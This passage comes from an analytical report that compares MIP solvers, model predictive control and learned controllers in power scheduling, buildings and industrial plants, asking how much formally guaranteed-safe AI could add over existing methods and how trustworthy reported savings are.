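All of this relies on the solver's bound being right. Anyone can check a schedule by putting its numbers into the constraints and adding up the cost. The claim that no cheaper schedule exists is much harder to check, because it covers every schedule the solver never tried. Commercial solvers are large programs that compute with rounded numbers and accept tiny violations of the constraints. An error in the solver could make the bound too high and the gap too small.

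A certificate removes the need to trust the solver, and the town's three stations are enough to show how. Imagine a trader who pays every station the same price per MWh. The total cost of a schedule is then what the trader pays out minus the stations' combined profit. The trader's payments are always 100 times the price. So if the stations can't earn more than a certain profit at that price, the schedule can't cost less than a certain amount. The whole proof that £3,100 is optimal has three lines:

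| Case | Price per MWh | Largest possible profits | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B on | £30 | A £400, B −£600, C £0 | £3,000 + £200 = £3,200 |
| B off, C on | £45 | A £1,600, C −£200 | £4,500 − £1,400 = £3,100 |
| B off, C off | none needed | none | impossible, since A supplies at most 80 MW |

The three cases cover every combination, and a checker needs only arithmetic to verify them, regardless of how the solver chose the prices or the order of branching. In a full-size problem, the certificate can become very long because it has a price for every constraint, a derivation for every cut and a line for every closed branch. Exact solvers also keep numbers as fractions, which removes rounding errors from the search itself but makes it slower.

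Rounding errors of a few parts in a million hardly matter in a power market that accepts a gap of 0.1 per cent, so the certificate is mainly useful there for catching a faulty program. It is more useful in a dispute. Market participants review PJM's schedules, and Streiffert and colleagues say that a schedule even 1 per cent from the best would fail that review. A generator's owner who suspects that the operator chose the wrong stations could check a certificate without trusting the operator's software.

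The certificate has a modest role in the argument about guaranteed-safe AI. It shows how little a competing method could save on the stated model, and it would do so equally well if a neural network had proposed the schedule.

### What a small gap leaves out

A rival method can still beat a perfectly solved MIP by using a better model. The possible gain from a better model is far less certain than the optimality gap, because the solver doesn't compute a bound for it.

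One simplification is in how unit-commitment programs model power flow. In an alternating-current network, the flow on each line depends on voltages as well as generation, and the equations are not linear. The programs replace these equations with fixed sensitivities, such as an extra 0.3 megawatts on a particular line for each megawatt added at a particular location. PJM's program then passes its schedule to a separate network analysis, which looks for lines that would overload if a piece of equipment failed. These are returned to the scheduling program as new constraints, and after two or three rounds there are usually no more to add. A planner that used the full equations might find room on lines that the approximation treats as full. It might also find that the cheap schedule needs expensive corrections, in which case the saving calculated with the approximate model could not have been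 achieved.

Uncertainty may matter more. The £3,100 schedule is optimal if the town needs exactly 100 MW. If demand is 125 MW, A and C together fall 5 MW short, while A and B could have met it. If each missing MWh costs the town £6,000, a 1 in 300 chance of demand reaching 125 MW is enough to make the £3,200 schedule the better choice. The solver would still report a gap of zero for the £3,100 schedule, because it was told that demand would be exactly 100 MW.

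Operators deal with this by holding reserves and by replanning as new information arrives. FERC's *Supplemental Notice of Technical Conference on Increasing Market and Planning Efficiency* (2026) describes a tool that New York's operator is developing to add or shift power stations after the day-ahead market has closed, and to keep batteries charged for later peaks. In simulations it reduced shortages and operating costs, though the summary gives no amounts. Staff at MISO have built a neural network that combines demand forecasts from several suppliers by learning when each supplier tends to be wrong. In a test on a limited period of past data, its forecasts were better than those of the best single supplier. The improvement comes from machine learning, but the existing MIP program still schedules the power stations, so the result is stronger evidence for improving forecasts than for replacing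 the optimiser.

Solving time is also a limit. MISO (2020) reports that a day-ahead run typically took three hours of a four-hour window, and that 11 results were late between 2012 and 2014, by half an hour on average. SEMO gave its solver five minutes to reach a gap of 1 per cent, which it did on 105 of the 154 days. On 24 days the gap was still above 1 per cent after half an hour. The cap on further improvement was therefore looser on those days, and a faster method had more room to help.

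That faster method needn't be AI. *A Novel Decomposition and Coordination Approach for Large Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* combines pricing from Lagrangian relaxation with small MIP problems for individual plants. On MISO cases with combined-cycle plants, whose gas and steam turbines can run in many combinations, it did significantly better within the time limit than a standard solver working on the whole problem. Another shortcut is to solve only the relaxation and round each station to on or off. In the town's case, this would switch B off and leave A running alone, 20 MW short, so rounding needs a repair step. The resulting schedules can still be compared with the bound from the relaxation.

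Operators and planners also simplify the problem so they can solve it in the time available. At the same FERC conference, Energy Exemplar, which sells power-market software, planned to show that fixing the battery schedules in advance and leaving out some network limits changes the pattern of generation and which lines are congested. The differences grow as storage becomes more important. A solver could reduce the optimality gap to zero on such a simplified model and still produce a schedule that costs more than necessary.

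### Telling a good MIP baseline from a poor one

Any claim that AI beats MIP depends on the MIP baseline, and the choice of baseline can affect the result more than the AI does. The solver's age is the easiest thing to check. Streiffert and colleagues cite a 17-generator problem that took 1,687 seconds with version 3.0 of CPLEX, a commercial solver, and 98 seconds with version 6.5 on the same type of computer. On PJM's 593-generator problem, version 7.1 ran for half an hour without reaching a gap of 0.1 per cent. Version 9.0 reached it in 386 seconds, with a schedule about $100,000 better. A study that used the older version as its baseline could have credited that $100,000 to the method it was testing.

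SEMO's test has this weakness because it used CPLEX 10, from 2006. According to SEMO's presentation, the 2007 release was three times as fast on problems that take between a minute and an hour. Some of the 24 days that never reached the 1 per cent gap might have reached it with a newer solver.

How the constraints are written can matter as much as the solver, and is harder for an outsider to judge. PJM's old program applied its limit on how fast a station could raise its output only when the station had just started. Reproducing that exception in MIP required extra whole-number variables. Streiffert and colleagues applied the limit in every hour instead, which made the new program both more realistic and faster. MISO (2020) lists similar work, including tighter descriptions of generators' price offers, the grouping of variables that affect the network in the same way, and a routine that polishes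 a nearly finished schedule. A research team that uses the textbook formulation and a solver's default settings has made none of these improvements.

A credible comparison reports the solver version, computer, time limit and final optimality gap in money for every run, and calculates the cost of both schedules with the most detailed model available. If the competing schedule costs less than the solver's lower bound, one of the two programs was solving a different problem, and the team has to find out which before claiming a saving.

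Outsiders can check some of this. FERC (2012) published model code and a unit-commitment test case based partly on PJM's market data. A study's MIP baseline was poor if a competent engineer with a current solver reaches a far smaller optimality gap on this case in the same time.

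## Measuring what model predictive control already delivers

Unit commitment decides hours in advance which generators will run. MPC is more often used for equipment that needs a new instruction every few minutes, such as a heat pump or a distillation column. Like a MIP solver, an MPC solver can often prove that each plan is the cheapest one under its model. But the yearly running cost also depends on forecasts and on what happens after the controller makes each plan. A small optimality gap on each plan therefore doesn't limit how much another controller could save over a year, so the evidence about MPC has to come mostly from trials on real equipment.

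### Three hours in a heated room

An MPC controller carries out only the first action of each plan, then plans again from the newly measured state of the system, such as a room's temperature. With *x* for the state, *u* for the action and *n* for the number of steps in the plan, the problem it solves each time is to minimise

ℓ(*x*₀, *u*₀) + ℓ(*x*₁, *u*₁) + … + ℓ(*x*ₙ₋₁, *u*ₙ₋₁) + *E*(*x*ₙ),

subject to *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), with every state and action inside its limits. Here *x*₀ is the measured state, ℓ is the cost of one step, *f* is the model, and *E* is an optional charge that depends on where the plan ends.

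Suppose it is 0 °C outside. Each hour the room loses a tenth of its temperature, and each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of heat adds 1 °C, so the next temperature is 0.9 times the present one plus the heat supplied. The room has to stay between 18 and 20 °C, and its electric heater can supply up to 5 kWh an hour. Electricity costs 10p per kWh in the first and fourth hours and 30p in the second, third and fifth. All these figures are invented. A controller that plans three hours ahead would proceed like this:

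| Hour | Measured temperature | Prices in the plan | Planned heat (kWh) | Heat supplied (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 °C | 10p, 30p, 30p | 3.8, 0, 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 19.5 °C | 30p, 30p, 10p | 0.45, 1.8, 1.8 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 18 °C | 30p, 10p, 30p | 1.8, 3.8, 0 | 1.8 |

The first plan costs 92p. Holding the room at 18 °C would take 1.8 kWh every hour and cost 126p. The plan is cheaper because 1 kWh bought for 10p in the first hour replaces 0.9 kWh that would cost 27p in the second. During the first hour someone opens a window, so the room reaches 19.5 °C instead of 20 °C. If the controller had kept to its first plan, the room would have cooled to 17.55 °C by the end of the second hour. It measures the lower temperature and buys 0.45 kWh to prevent this. At the third hour, the controller can first take account of the high price in the fifth, so it raises the heat planned for the fourth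 from 1.8 to 3.8 kWh.

A timer that warms the room to 20 °C before each expensive period would save almost as much. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* that people can write good rules for simple tariffs. They expect advanced control to gain more under complicated tariffs, but had too few reliable trials to test this.

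### Proofs that MPC can carry

The room is easy to control because the heater can hold any permitted temperature for as long as necessary. A train approaching the end of its track is harder to control. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 200 metres to stop. Suppose the controller plans five seconds ahead and requires only that the train not hit the buffers in that time. With 150 metres left, many plans meet that requirement, since the train covers at most 100 metres in five seconds. But the train can no longer stop before the buffers, and within a few seconds no plan will meet the requirement.

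The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a set of states where some known action keeps the system within its limits forever. For the train, this could be standing still with the brakes on. Once the controller has carried out the first second of such a plan, the remaining four seconds plus one more second of standing still make a new permissible plan. So if there is a permissible plan at the start, there is one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that this argument assumes an exact model and limits that don't change.

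The controller can also follow the leftover plan for another step if the solver runs out of time. Some commercial software has had a related safeguard for decades. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes a product whose solver produces permissible plans before it finds the best one, so the controller can stop it early.

Guaranteeing recursive feasibility restricts the states the controller can handle. If every plan must bring the train to a standstill within five seconds, the train can never exceed 5 metres a second. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) states that a smaller terminal set leaves fewer starting states with a permissible plan. The engineer can plan further ahead, which takes more computing, or work out a larger terminal set. For the train, that set could contain every state in which the remaining distance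 is at least half the square of the speed, since full braking would still stop it within that distance.

Stability is a separate guarantee, that the system settles at its target instead of swinging around it. For this proof, the cost of a step must be zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The final charge *E* must also fall by at least the cost of a step whenever the controller takes one more step with the known terminal action. The leftover plan then saves the cost of the step just taken, and the fall in *E* pays for the step added at the end. This gives

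cost of the new best plan ≤ cost of the old plan − cost of the step just taken.

The total can't fall below zero, so the cost of each step has to shrink towards zero, and the system approaches its target. *On the Approximation of Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2018) proves stability this way, using the optimal cost as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system is at rest. A winter heating bill doesn't meet these conditions, because there is no target at which heating is free. Feasibility is the more useful guarantee for the room.

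Both proofs fail if someone opens a window that the model leaves out. Robust MPC deals with this by assuming a bound on the disturbances, and tube MPC is a common version. Suppose windows and visitors can change the room's temperature by up to 0.5 °C an hour in either direction. The controller plans for an imaginary room without disturbances, then adds or removes 0.9 kWh for each degree the real room is below or above the plan. This cancels the error that would have carried over, so the real temperature stays within 0.5 °C of the plan, in a band called the tube. If the planned temperature stays between 18.5 and 19.5 °C, and the plan leaves 0.45 kWh of the heater's range free for corrections in each direction, the real room always stays between 18 and 20 °C. Recursive feasibility then follows as before, because nothing disturbs the imaginary room.

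The narrower band leaves less room for heating in advance. Over a repeating three-hour price cycle of 10p, 30p and 30p, the cheapest plan costs 112.5p, compared with 92p for a controller that ignores disturbances and sometimes breaks the limits. An operator without a bound might stay a full degree clear of each limit, which means holding the room at 19 °C and costs 133p. Planning with the proven bound therefore costs 20.5p more than ignoring disturbances and 20.5p less than keeping the one-degree margin.

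Chance-constrained MPC allows a limited probability of breaking a limit. If the hourly disturbance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, and the room may break each limit 5 per cent of the time, the plan needs a margin of 0.33 °C and costs about 105p. If the engineer knows the standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, the margin rises to 0.87 °C and the cost to about 128p. The 5 per cent allowance also permits up to 438 hours of violations a year if the plan always runs along one limit. Because a normal distribution has no largest value, a disturbance will eventually push the room so far outside its limits that no permissible plan exists. The controller then needs a rule for bringing the room back within them.

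Each of these controllers has a specification, a stated model and an argument connecting them. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe system by the same structure, so having a guarantee doesn't distinguish verified AI from conventional control. The textbook proofs cover an algorithm on paper, while a certificate for the gatekeeper would have to be machine-checkable, but an engineer could write the argument for tube MPC in that form too. A verified neural network would then have to be better on running cost, computing time or engineering effort.

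### How industry regards the proofs

Qin and Badgwell collected data from vendors in 1999 and found that MPC products generally had no guarantee of stability, even if the model was perfect. Engineers tested their settings in simulation instead, but they couldn't simulate every combination of limits that might apply at once. Only one vendor used estimates of model error in designing the controller. One product, which switched itself off if a plan ended too far from its target, came close to having a stability guarantee.

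Qin and Badgwell add that practitioners did not see stability as a serious problem. They wanted to know which variables to control, when a model was good enough to stop testing the plant, and why a controller was performing badly. This evidence is old and comes from one industry, but a later survey by the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control suggests the same (IFAC, 2019). About two-thirds of respondents said that MPC had had a high impact, while only about a quarter said so of robust control, the branch of the field that designs for bounded model error. The survey measures opinions about impact and doesn't explain them, but it gives little sign that industry had been waiting for proofs before adopting MPC.

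### Savings in refineries

The vendors reported more than 4,600 applications by 1999, over twice as many as five years before, and 67 per cent of those they classified were in refining. Badgwell and Qin, in *Model-Predictive Control in Practice*, still describe refineries and chemical plants as the places where the technology has gained most acceptance. The vendors' count is a poor measure of the market because each vendor decided what to count as an application. One application might be a controller for an entire chemical plant, or a single controller design for a car engine, sold thousands of times.

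There is less evidence about financial gains. The developers of an early MPC system reported in the 1970s that it earned $150,000 a year on one refinery column by increasing the flow of a lighter product, and saved $220,000 a year in energy on two columns at a PVC plant. Qin and Badgwell repeat these figures without giving a baseline or trial length.

The developers' explanation of where the money comes from is more useful. Steadier control adds little profit by itself, and most of the gain comes from moving the target closer to the permitted limit. Suppose a product may contain at most 5 per cent of an impurity, and the old controller lets the level vary by 2 percentage points either way. The operator has to aim for 3 per cent. If MPC halves that variation, the operator can aim for 4 per cent and spend less on purification.

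MPC has been releasing this kind of margin for about fifty years, mostly without proofs. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI hope that a proof will release it too, but a proof can add only the part that operators still keep because they don't trust the model. That part is smaller in plants that already have good MPC.

### Savings in buildings and cooling plants

Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed every peer-reviewed field trial they could find of MPC and RL in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Of 2,892 papers on the subject, only 4 per cent described field trials. They included 104 papers and 206 tests in the review, and judged that 71 per cent of the papers used methods that could give unreliable results.

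They discarded tests that compared a real building under the new controller with a simulated one under the old controller. The simulation's error is often as large as the saving, and researchers can adjust the simulation, perhaps without realising it, until the old controller looks wasteful. They also discarded most tests that covered only a few rooms. In commercial buildings, these tests showed average energy savings of 27 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for tests of whole buildings.

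Finally, they discarded tests shorter than a week. In homes, average cost savings were 57 per cent in the short tests and 22 per cent in the longer ones. A likely reason is that the new controller starts with warm walls and leaves them cooler, so the cost of warming them again comes after the test, when the old controller is back in use.

*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) reports a simulation in which heating was optimised in one zone of a two-zone building over five cold days in Indiana. The zone's heating cost fell from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of 18 per cent. But that zone was cooler and drew heat through the inner walls, so heating the rest of the building cost $1.21 more. The saving for the whole building was $0.62 out of $40.66, or 1.5 per cent.

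If prices change slowly, the ratio of false to true savings equals the ratio of heat flow between the zones to heat flow between the controlled zone and the outdoors, each measured per degree of temperature difference. Here these rates were 90 and 45 watts per degree, so the true saving was about a third of the apparent one. In a zone with no outside walls, the whole saving would be false.

After the reviewers had also removed tests with incomplete reporting, 53 remained. Cost savings averaged 16 per cent in homes and 13 per cent in commercial buildings, with longer tests given more weight. Both averages combine tests of MPC and RL. In *Prime Time for Model-Predictive Control*, Pritoni, Kim and colleagues (2026) report newer results from four MPC projects in California that their group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory helped to test between 2022 and 2025.

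| Setting | Reported saving | Compared with | Trial length | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery column, 1970s | $150,000 a year | Not given | Not given | Developers, cited by Qin and Badgwell |
| Homes, 25 reliable tests of MPC or RL | 16% of cost | Measured ordinary control | At least 7 days | Khabbazi and colleagues |
| Commercial buildings, 28 reliable tests of MPC or RL | 13% of cost | Measured ordinary control | At least 7 days | Khabbazi and colleagues |
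| House in Indiana | 18.1% of heat-pump energy | Constant thermostat setting | One month | Mulayim and colleagues |
| House in California | 50–70% of cost | Baseline load profile | Not given | Pritoni and colleagues |
| Six small commercial buildings, California | About 10% of cost | Not given | Not given | Pritoni and colleagues |
| Large office, California | 50–60% of cost | The building's default controller | Not given | Pritoni and colleagues |
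| Campus cooling plant, California | About 10% of cost | Manual operation | Not given | Pritoni and colleagues |

The Californian figures are preliminary, and they are percentages of the cost of running the controlled equipment, which may be much less than the whole bill. The prices were also fictitious, although the researchers based them on conditions in the Californian grid. This matters because savings from shifting demand depend on how much prices vary. In the room example, MPC saves 27 per cent compared with holding the room at 18 °C, but it would save nothing under a flat tariff.

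The large office saved so much partly because its default controller often heated and cooled at the same time to keep a minority of rooms comfortable. MPC reduced this waste, but an engineer might also have done so by rewriting the old rules, as with the outdated cap on the battery.

The campus plant is the closest of these cases to industrial cooling. It has a 5-megawatt solar array and a tank that holds 2 million gallons of chilled water. MPC cut the cooling load by about 80 per cent during expensive hours, but the bill fell by only about 10 per cent because the chillers still had to do most of that cooling at other times. A factory or data centre without a large tank couldn't shift its load this way, so the 10 per cent saving doesn't apply to industrial cooling in general.

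Khabbazi and colleagues estimate that energy for heating, ventilation and air conditioning costs the world about $1 trillion a year. Thirteen per cent of that is $130bn, which a supporter of any new controller could quote as the potential saving. But that figure leaves out the cost of installation, and the trials behind it used conventional MPC and unverified RL.

### Why MPC remains unused

Installation is expensive because each building needs its own model. Only 13 of the 104 papers in the review gave any information on costs. In one commercial building, MPC took 239 person-days: 70 for preparation, 79 for building and integrating the model, 30 for writing the control software, and 60 for deployment and maintenance. A residential project took 190 days, and the engineers expected to repeat 40 of them in each new house. Mulayim and colleagues later estimated that a new house would take only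 about nine days.

Whether model predictive control (MPC) pays for itself depends on the size of the bill. If an engineer costs £400 a day and a household spends £1,500 a year on heating, a 16 per cent saving is worth £240 a year. The household would take 67 years to recover the cost of 40 days of engineering work, or 15 years for nine days. An office that saves 13 per cent on a £100,000 annual bill would recover the cost of 239 days in a little over seven years, ignoring upkeep. The size of the bill also explains why refineries adopted MPC early and most houses still use a thermostat.

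Hardware is a smaller obstacle. One commercial project in the review spent $975 on MPC equipment and recovered that money after 13 heating months. Others needed new sensors, or a weather forecast that cost a few hundred dollars a year. Computing time hardly matters in a building where the controller acts every five to sixty minutes, but it matters more for fast machinery. In several of the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed, solving time grew with the cube of the number of planned moves, so a plan with twice as many moves took eight times as long to compute. With faster methods that already existed at the time, it would have taken only twice as long.

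Pritoni and colleagues also report that designing an MPC controller took weeks to months, although some of that time went on research that a commercial installer could skip. Highly trained researchers then had to keep watching the controller because equipment changes, sensors fail and internet connections drop. The field calls this arrangement "PhD-in-the-loop". Operators also worry that an automatic controller might cause widespread mechanical failures, and it is unclear who would be liable.

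A formal guarantee wouldn't reduce the cost of modelling and would probably increase it. Tube MPC needs a justified bound on the disturbances as well as a model, and finding that bound takes more data. A guarantee also can't repair a lost connection. Mulayim and colleagues cite a trial of advanced controllers in a commercial building in which failures often came from communication errors rather than the control algorithms. A proof could cover a backup that takes over when data stop arriving, but the savings wouldn't resume until someone restored the connection.

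Operators' fear of failures is the barrier that best fits ARIA's argument. A proof might reassure them, but only if it covered the failures they have in mind. A proof that rooms will stay above 18 °C would not reassure an operator who is worried about a compressor failing. There may also be an easier way to gain their trust. In the Californian house, MPC planned appliance use and car charging a day ahead, while a separate rule-based controller checked the electrical current several times a second and cut demand before it could overload the panel. The owner needed to trust only the rule-based controller, so MPC could operate above it without a proof.

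A guarantee could save the most work in testing. Qin and Badgwell expected proofs of robust stability to greatly reduce the time engineers spend tuning and testing controllers. With a proof of how much model error a controller can tolerate, engineers would also know when to stop testing the plant, which is one of the questions practitioners raised. But in the commercial building that took 239 person-days, even a guarantee that eliminated all 60 days of deployment and maintenance would have left about three-quarters of the work.

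## Measuring what machine learning adds without a proof

Some operators have installed learned controllers without any proof. Estimating how much a guarantee adds requires knowing how well these systems perform without one. Machine learning can supply forecasts to a conventional optimiser, replace the optimiser with a fast approximation, or control equipment directly after learning by trial and error. Language models can also write or improve the optimiser's code.

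### Better forecasts for the same optimiser

The least disruptive use of machine learning is to improve the inputs to an existing program. MISO's neural network for combining demand forecasts does this, and Britain's grid operator uses machine learning to help set its reserve. The conventional program still makes the plan, so the operator's existing checks stay in place.

It is hard to find out how much money this saves. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that researchers usually report an accurate forecast as a result in itself and don't measure the energy it saves.

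Accuracy is a poor substitute for that measurement. In the town with three power stations, suppose demand is 100 MW in 49 hours out of 50 and 125 MW in the other. Without a forecast, the operator runs stations A and B every hour to be safe. A perfect forecast would let it run the cheaper pair, A and C, in the normal hours, saving £100 each time, or £98 an hour on average. But if the forecast misses a peak, A and C leave the town 5 megawatt-hours short, and the hour costs £30,050 more than with A and B. The operator is better off without the forecast if it misses more than about one peak in six. A forecast that always predicts 100 MW is right 98 per cent of the time, but following it would cost the operator an average of £503 an hour more than having no forecast.

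A useful test is therefore to run the same optimiser on the old and new forecasts and compare the resulting costs. Running it on hindsight forecasts as well gives a rough ceiling on the saving. In the Berlin air-conditioning study by Bayer and colleagues, that ceiling was about 3 percentage points above the saving with ordinary forecasts.

### Networks that imitate a solver

Once a grid operator has decided which power stations to run, it has to set their outputs. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest outputs the grid can carry. The AC version uses the full equations for alternating current, and the simpler DC version replaces them with linear ones. Operators solve this problem repeatedly with slightly different demand, so a neural network can learn to predict the solution directly.

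*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) tested neural networks on 5,000 new cases. Networks that predicted voltages were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than a conventional solver, but left small mismatches between supply and demand. Networks that predicted the power stations' outputs needed a conventional power-flow calculation afterwards, which removed the mismatch but cut the speed-up to between 40 and 140 times. Both kinds achieved at least 95.8 per cent cost optimality and, on average, violated the grid's limits slightly.

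The method in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (Chen, Knueven and Jones, 2026) came closer to the optimum. A neural network predicts a correction to the DC solution, and an optimisation step then restores a full AC solution. The method was 40 times faster than the conventional one, with an optimality gap below 1 per cent and an average constraint violation of around 0.0001.

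Even a 1 per cent gap is large for a power market. PJM accepted a gap of only 0.1 per cent in its day-ahead schedules. That is a different problem, but it suggests that a faster, slightly worse answer is not worth using if the solver already finishes in time. Speed is more useful when an operator wants to examine thousands of possible situations. *Optimization Learning* (2025), for example, uses fast approximations to assess risk on a transmission system in real time.

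The headline speed-up also depends on how often the network fails. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that uses a language model to develop algorithms. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the agent improved a neural network for AC optimal power flow so that it found feasible solutions in over 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. If a conventional solver has to handle the failures, and the network is *s* times faster and fails in a fraction *f* of cases, then

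overall speed-up = 1 / (1/*s* + *f*).

With 86 per cent failures, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1.16 times, however fast the network is. AlphaEvolve's improvement cut failures to 12 per cent, which raises the limit to 8.3 times, so it helps far more than making the original network a thousand times faster would.

*LUMINA* (May 2026) called feasibility "non-negotiable" for these networks and noted that the field lacked a systematic benchmark with common tasks and tuning budgets. *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026) is a more recent attempt at a common benchmark. Without one, it is hard to interpret claims such as the one in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* that its GENCO network is orders of magnitude faster than classical AC solvers.

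Several designs keep some of the speed and let conventional software check the answer. An interior-point solver approaches the optimum in a series of steps. The early steps reveal a good deal about where the optimum is, while the later ones take more computation and mostly ensure feasibility. In *Learning Interior Point Method Central Path Projection for Optimal Power Flow* (2025), a network skips many of the later steps by predicting where they will end, and a final solver step checks that the answer is feasible.

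Another design puts the network inside the optimiser. A common type of artificial neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. A MIP solver can represent this choice with a 0-or-1 variable, as it does for a power station that is off or on. *Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate* (2026) uses a small network in this way to model voltages in a local grid. The solver can still prove that its plan is optimal, but only for the learned model, whose voltages may be wrong.

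Machine learning can also help produce a proof. *Optimization Learning* describes networks that predict a problem's dual solution, which in the town's case is a price for power. As in the town's certificate, any price gives a valid lower bound on the cost. The best price for the relaxed problem is £40 per megawatt-hour, which gives a bound of £2,800. If a network predicted £38, the bound would be £2,760, weaker but still valid. Nobody has to verify the network, because its output can be checked with simple arithmetic.

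### Google's cooling trials

A reinforcement learning (RL) controller learns from the results of its own actions or from records of another controller's actions, rather than by imitating a solver. The best-known applications grew out of work on Google's data centres. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings, which data-centre managers could accept or reject. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the saving at around 40 per cent of the energy used for cooling.

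By August 2018 the software was controlling the equipment itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports an average saving of about 30 per cent, up from 12 per cent when autonomous control began. But the baseline was the data centres' own past performance, so the figure may include the effect of other changes.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) later ran a better-designed trial, reported in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted the system for a university's cooling plant and for a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller alternated daily with a rule-based controller from Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. They excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours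 with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Engineers had tuned those rules beforehand, so they were probably a stronger baseline than an average plant's controller. But the trial didn't include an MPC controller, which might have saved as much.

Every five minutes, the controller considered about 100,000 possible combinations of settings. For each one, a group of neural networks predicted the plant's energy use and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. The controller discarded any combination for which

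average prediction + α × spread of the predictions > limit,

where α sets how cautious it is. Suppose the water must stay below 8 °C, and the networks predict 7.6 °C on average with a spread of 0.3 °C. The settings pass if α is 1, because the sum is 7.9 °C, and fail if α is 2. From the remaining combinations, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again allowing for uncertainty, and occasionally tried another to learn from the result.

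The learned controller had to experiment because the old rules had used many of the same settings throughout, so past data contained little information about what other settings would do. Networks trained on these data often predicted energy use from the plant's condition alone, regardless of the settings. An operator who wants a learned controller may therefore have to let it try unfamiliar actions on real equipment.

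*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the trial as two live experiments, not as evidence of a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed RL, because it requires a public primary source showing that the controller used RL. Luo and colleagues, however, write that their core RL algorithm is similar to the one used in the data centres. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds more generally that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms.

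### Reinforcement learning against MPC

When researchers compare RL with MPC, learning usually adds little. In the simulated Brussels house studied by Liebeskind and colleagues, an ordinary controller without forecasts used 2.50 kilowatt-hours per square metre. MPC used 14 per cent less, and the two RL controllers used 15 to 16 per cent less but caused about twice as much discomfort as MPC.

They also compared the controllers over a range of trade-offs between energy and comfort. MPC could match or beat 12 of the 24 results from one RL algorithm, and 17 of the 24 from the other, on both energy and comfort. The first RL algorithm could do the same for only 7 of MPC's 24 results, and the second for only 3. RL did best in mild weather and MPC in cold weather, although MPC had better information throughout.

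In other comparisons, MPC's lead ranges from slight to large, or there is no clear winner. The Indiana results in the table below come from Mulayim and colleagues, who also cite the testbed comparison. Liebeskind and colleagues cite the other two.

| Test | Saving with MPC | Saving with RL |
|---|---|---|
| Building energy system, simulated year | 7.2 to 8.4% of energy | 7.1% of energy |
| Shifting household demand | Reference | 62% of MPC's cost saving |
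| Commercial building testbed | Over 50% of energy | 48% of energy |
| House in Indiana, adjusted for outdoor temperature | 18.1% of energy | 20.9% of energy |
| Same house, adjusted for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature | 11.3% of energy | 8.0% of energy |

In the two Indiana rows, RL appears to save more energy than MPC, but it also kept the house cooler, which saves energy under any controller. After Mulayim and colleagues removed that effect, MPC saved more, though the difference was not statistically significant and the tests took place two years apart.

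Mulayim and colleagues point out that the boundary between MPC and this kind of RL is blurry, since both plan with a model of the house. Their RL controller updated its model every day, and in the final model, sunshine cooled the house. The controller still saved energy, but a guarantee based on that model would have been unreliable on sunny days. A model can therefore be accurate enough to save energy but too inaccurate to support a proof.

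RL chooses actions much faster than MPC. In the Brussels study, a trained network took 22 microseconds to choose its next action, while MPC took about 4 seconds. A heat pump doesn't need that speed, but the shorter computing time might allow cheaper hardware.

### Four years in a chemical plant

RL may add more where conventional control has failed. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese producer of synthetic rubber, has a distillation column that purifies butadiene, one of its raw materials. Operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they tried and failed to automate the valves with the ordinary control system and with advanced process control, a family of methods that includes MPC.

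Yokogawa, which supplies industrial control systems, trained an RL controller in a simulator built from the plant's data. Engineers reviewed its behaviour, and for six months operators checked its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. In January and February 2022, the controller ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover, and all the product met its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system after almost a year of field testing.

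In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant's operator, ENEOS Materials, says the system has run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. It used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. Yokogawa sponsored this coverage, and Sakura was speaking at Yokogawa's user conference.

This is good evidence that an unverified learned controller can stay in service for years. It is weaker evidence of how much learning is worth, because the 40 per cent saving is measured against manual control. Learning deserves credit for the whole saving if conventional control can't handle this column, but for less if MPC could have done so with a better model. Neither account describes how thoroughly the engineers tried to make MPC work.

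### Safeguards without a proof

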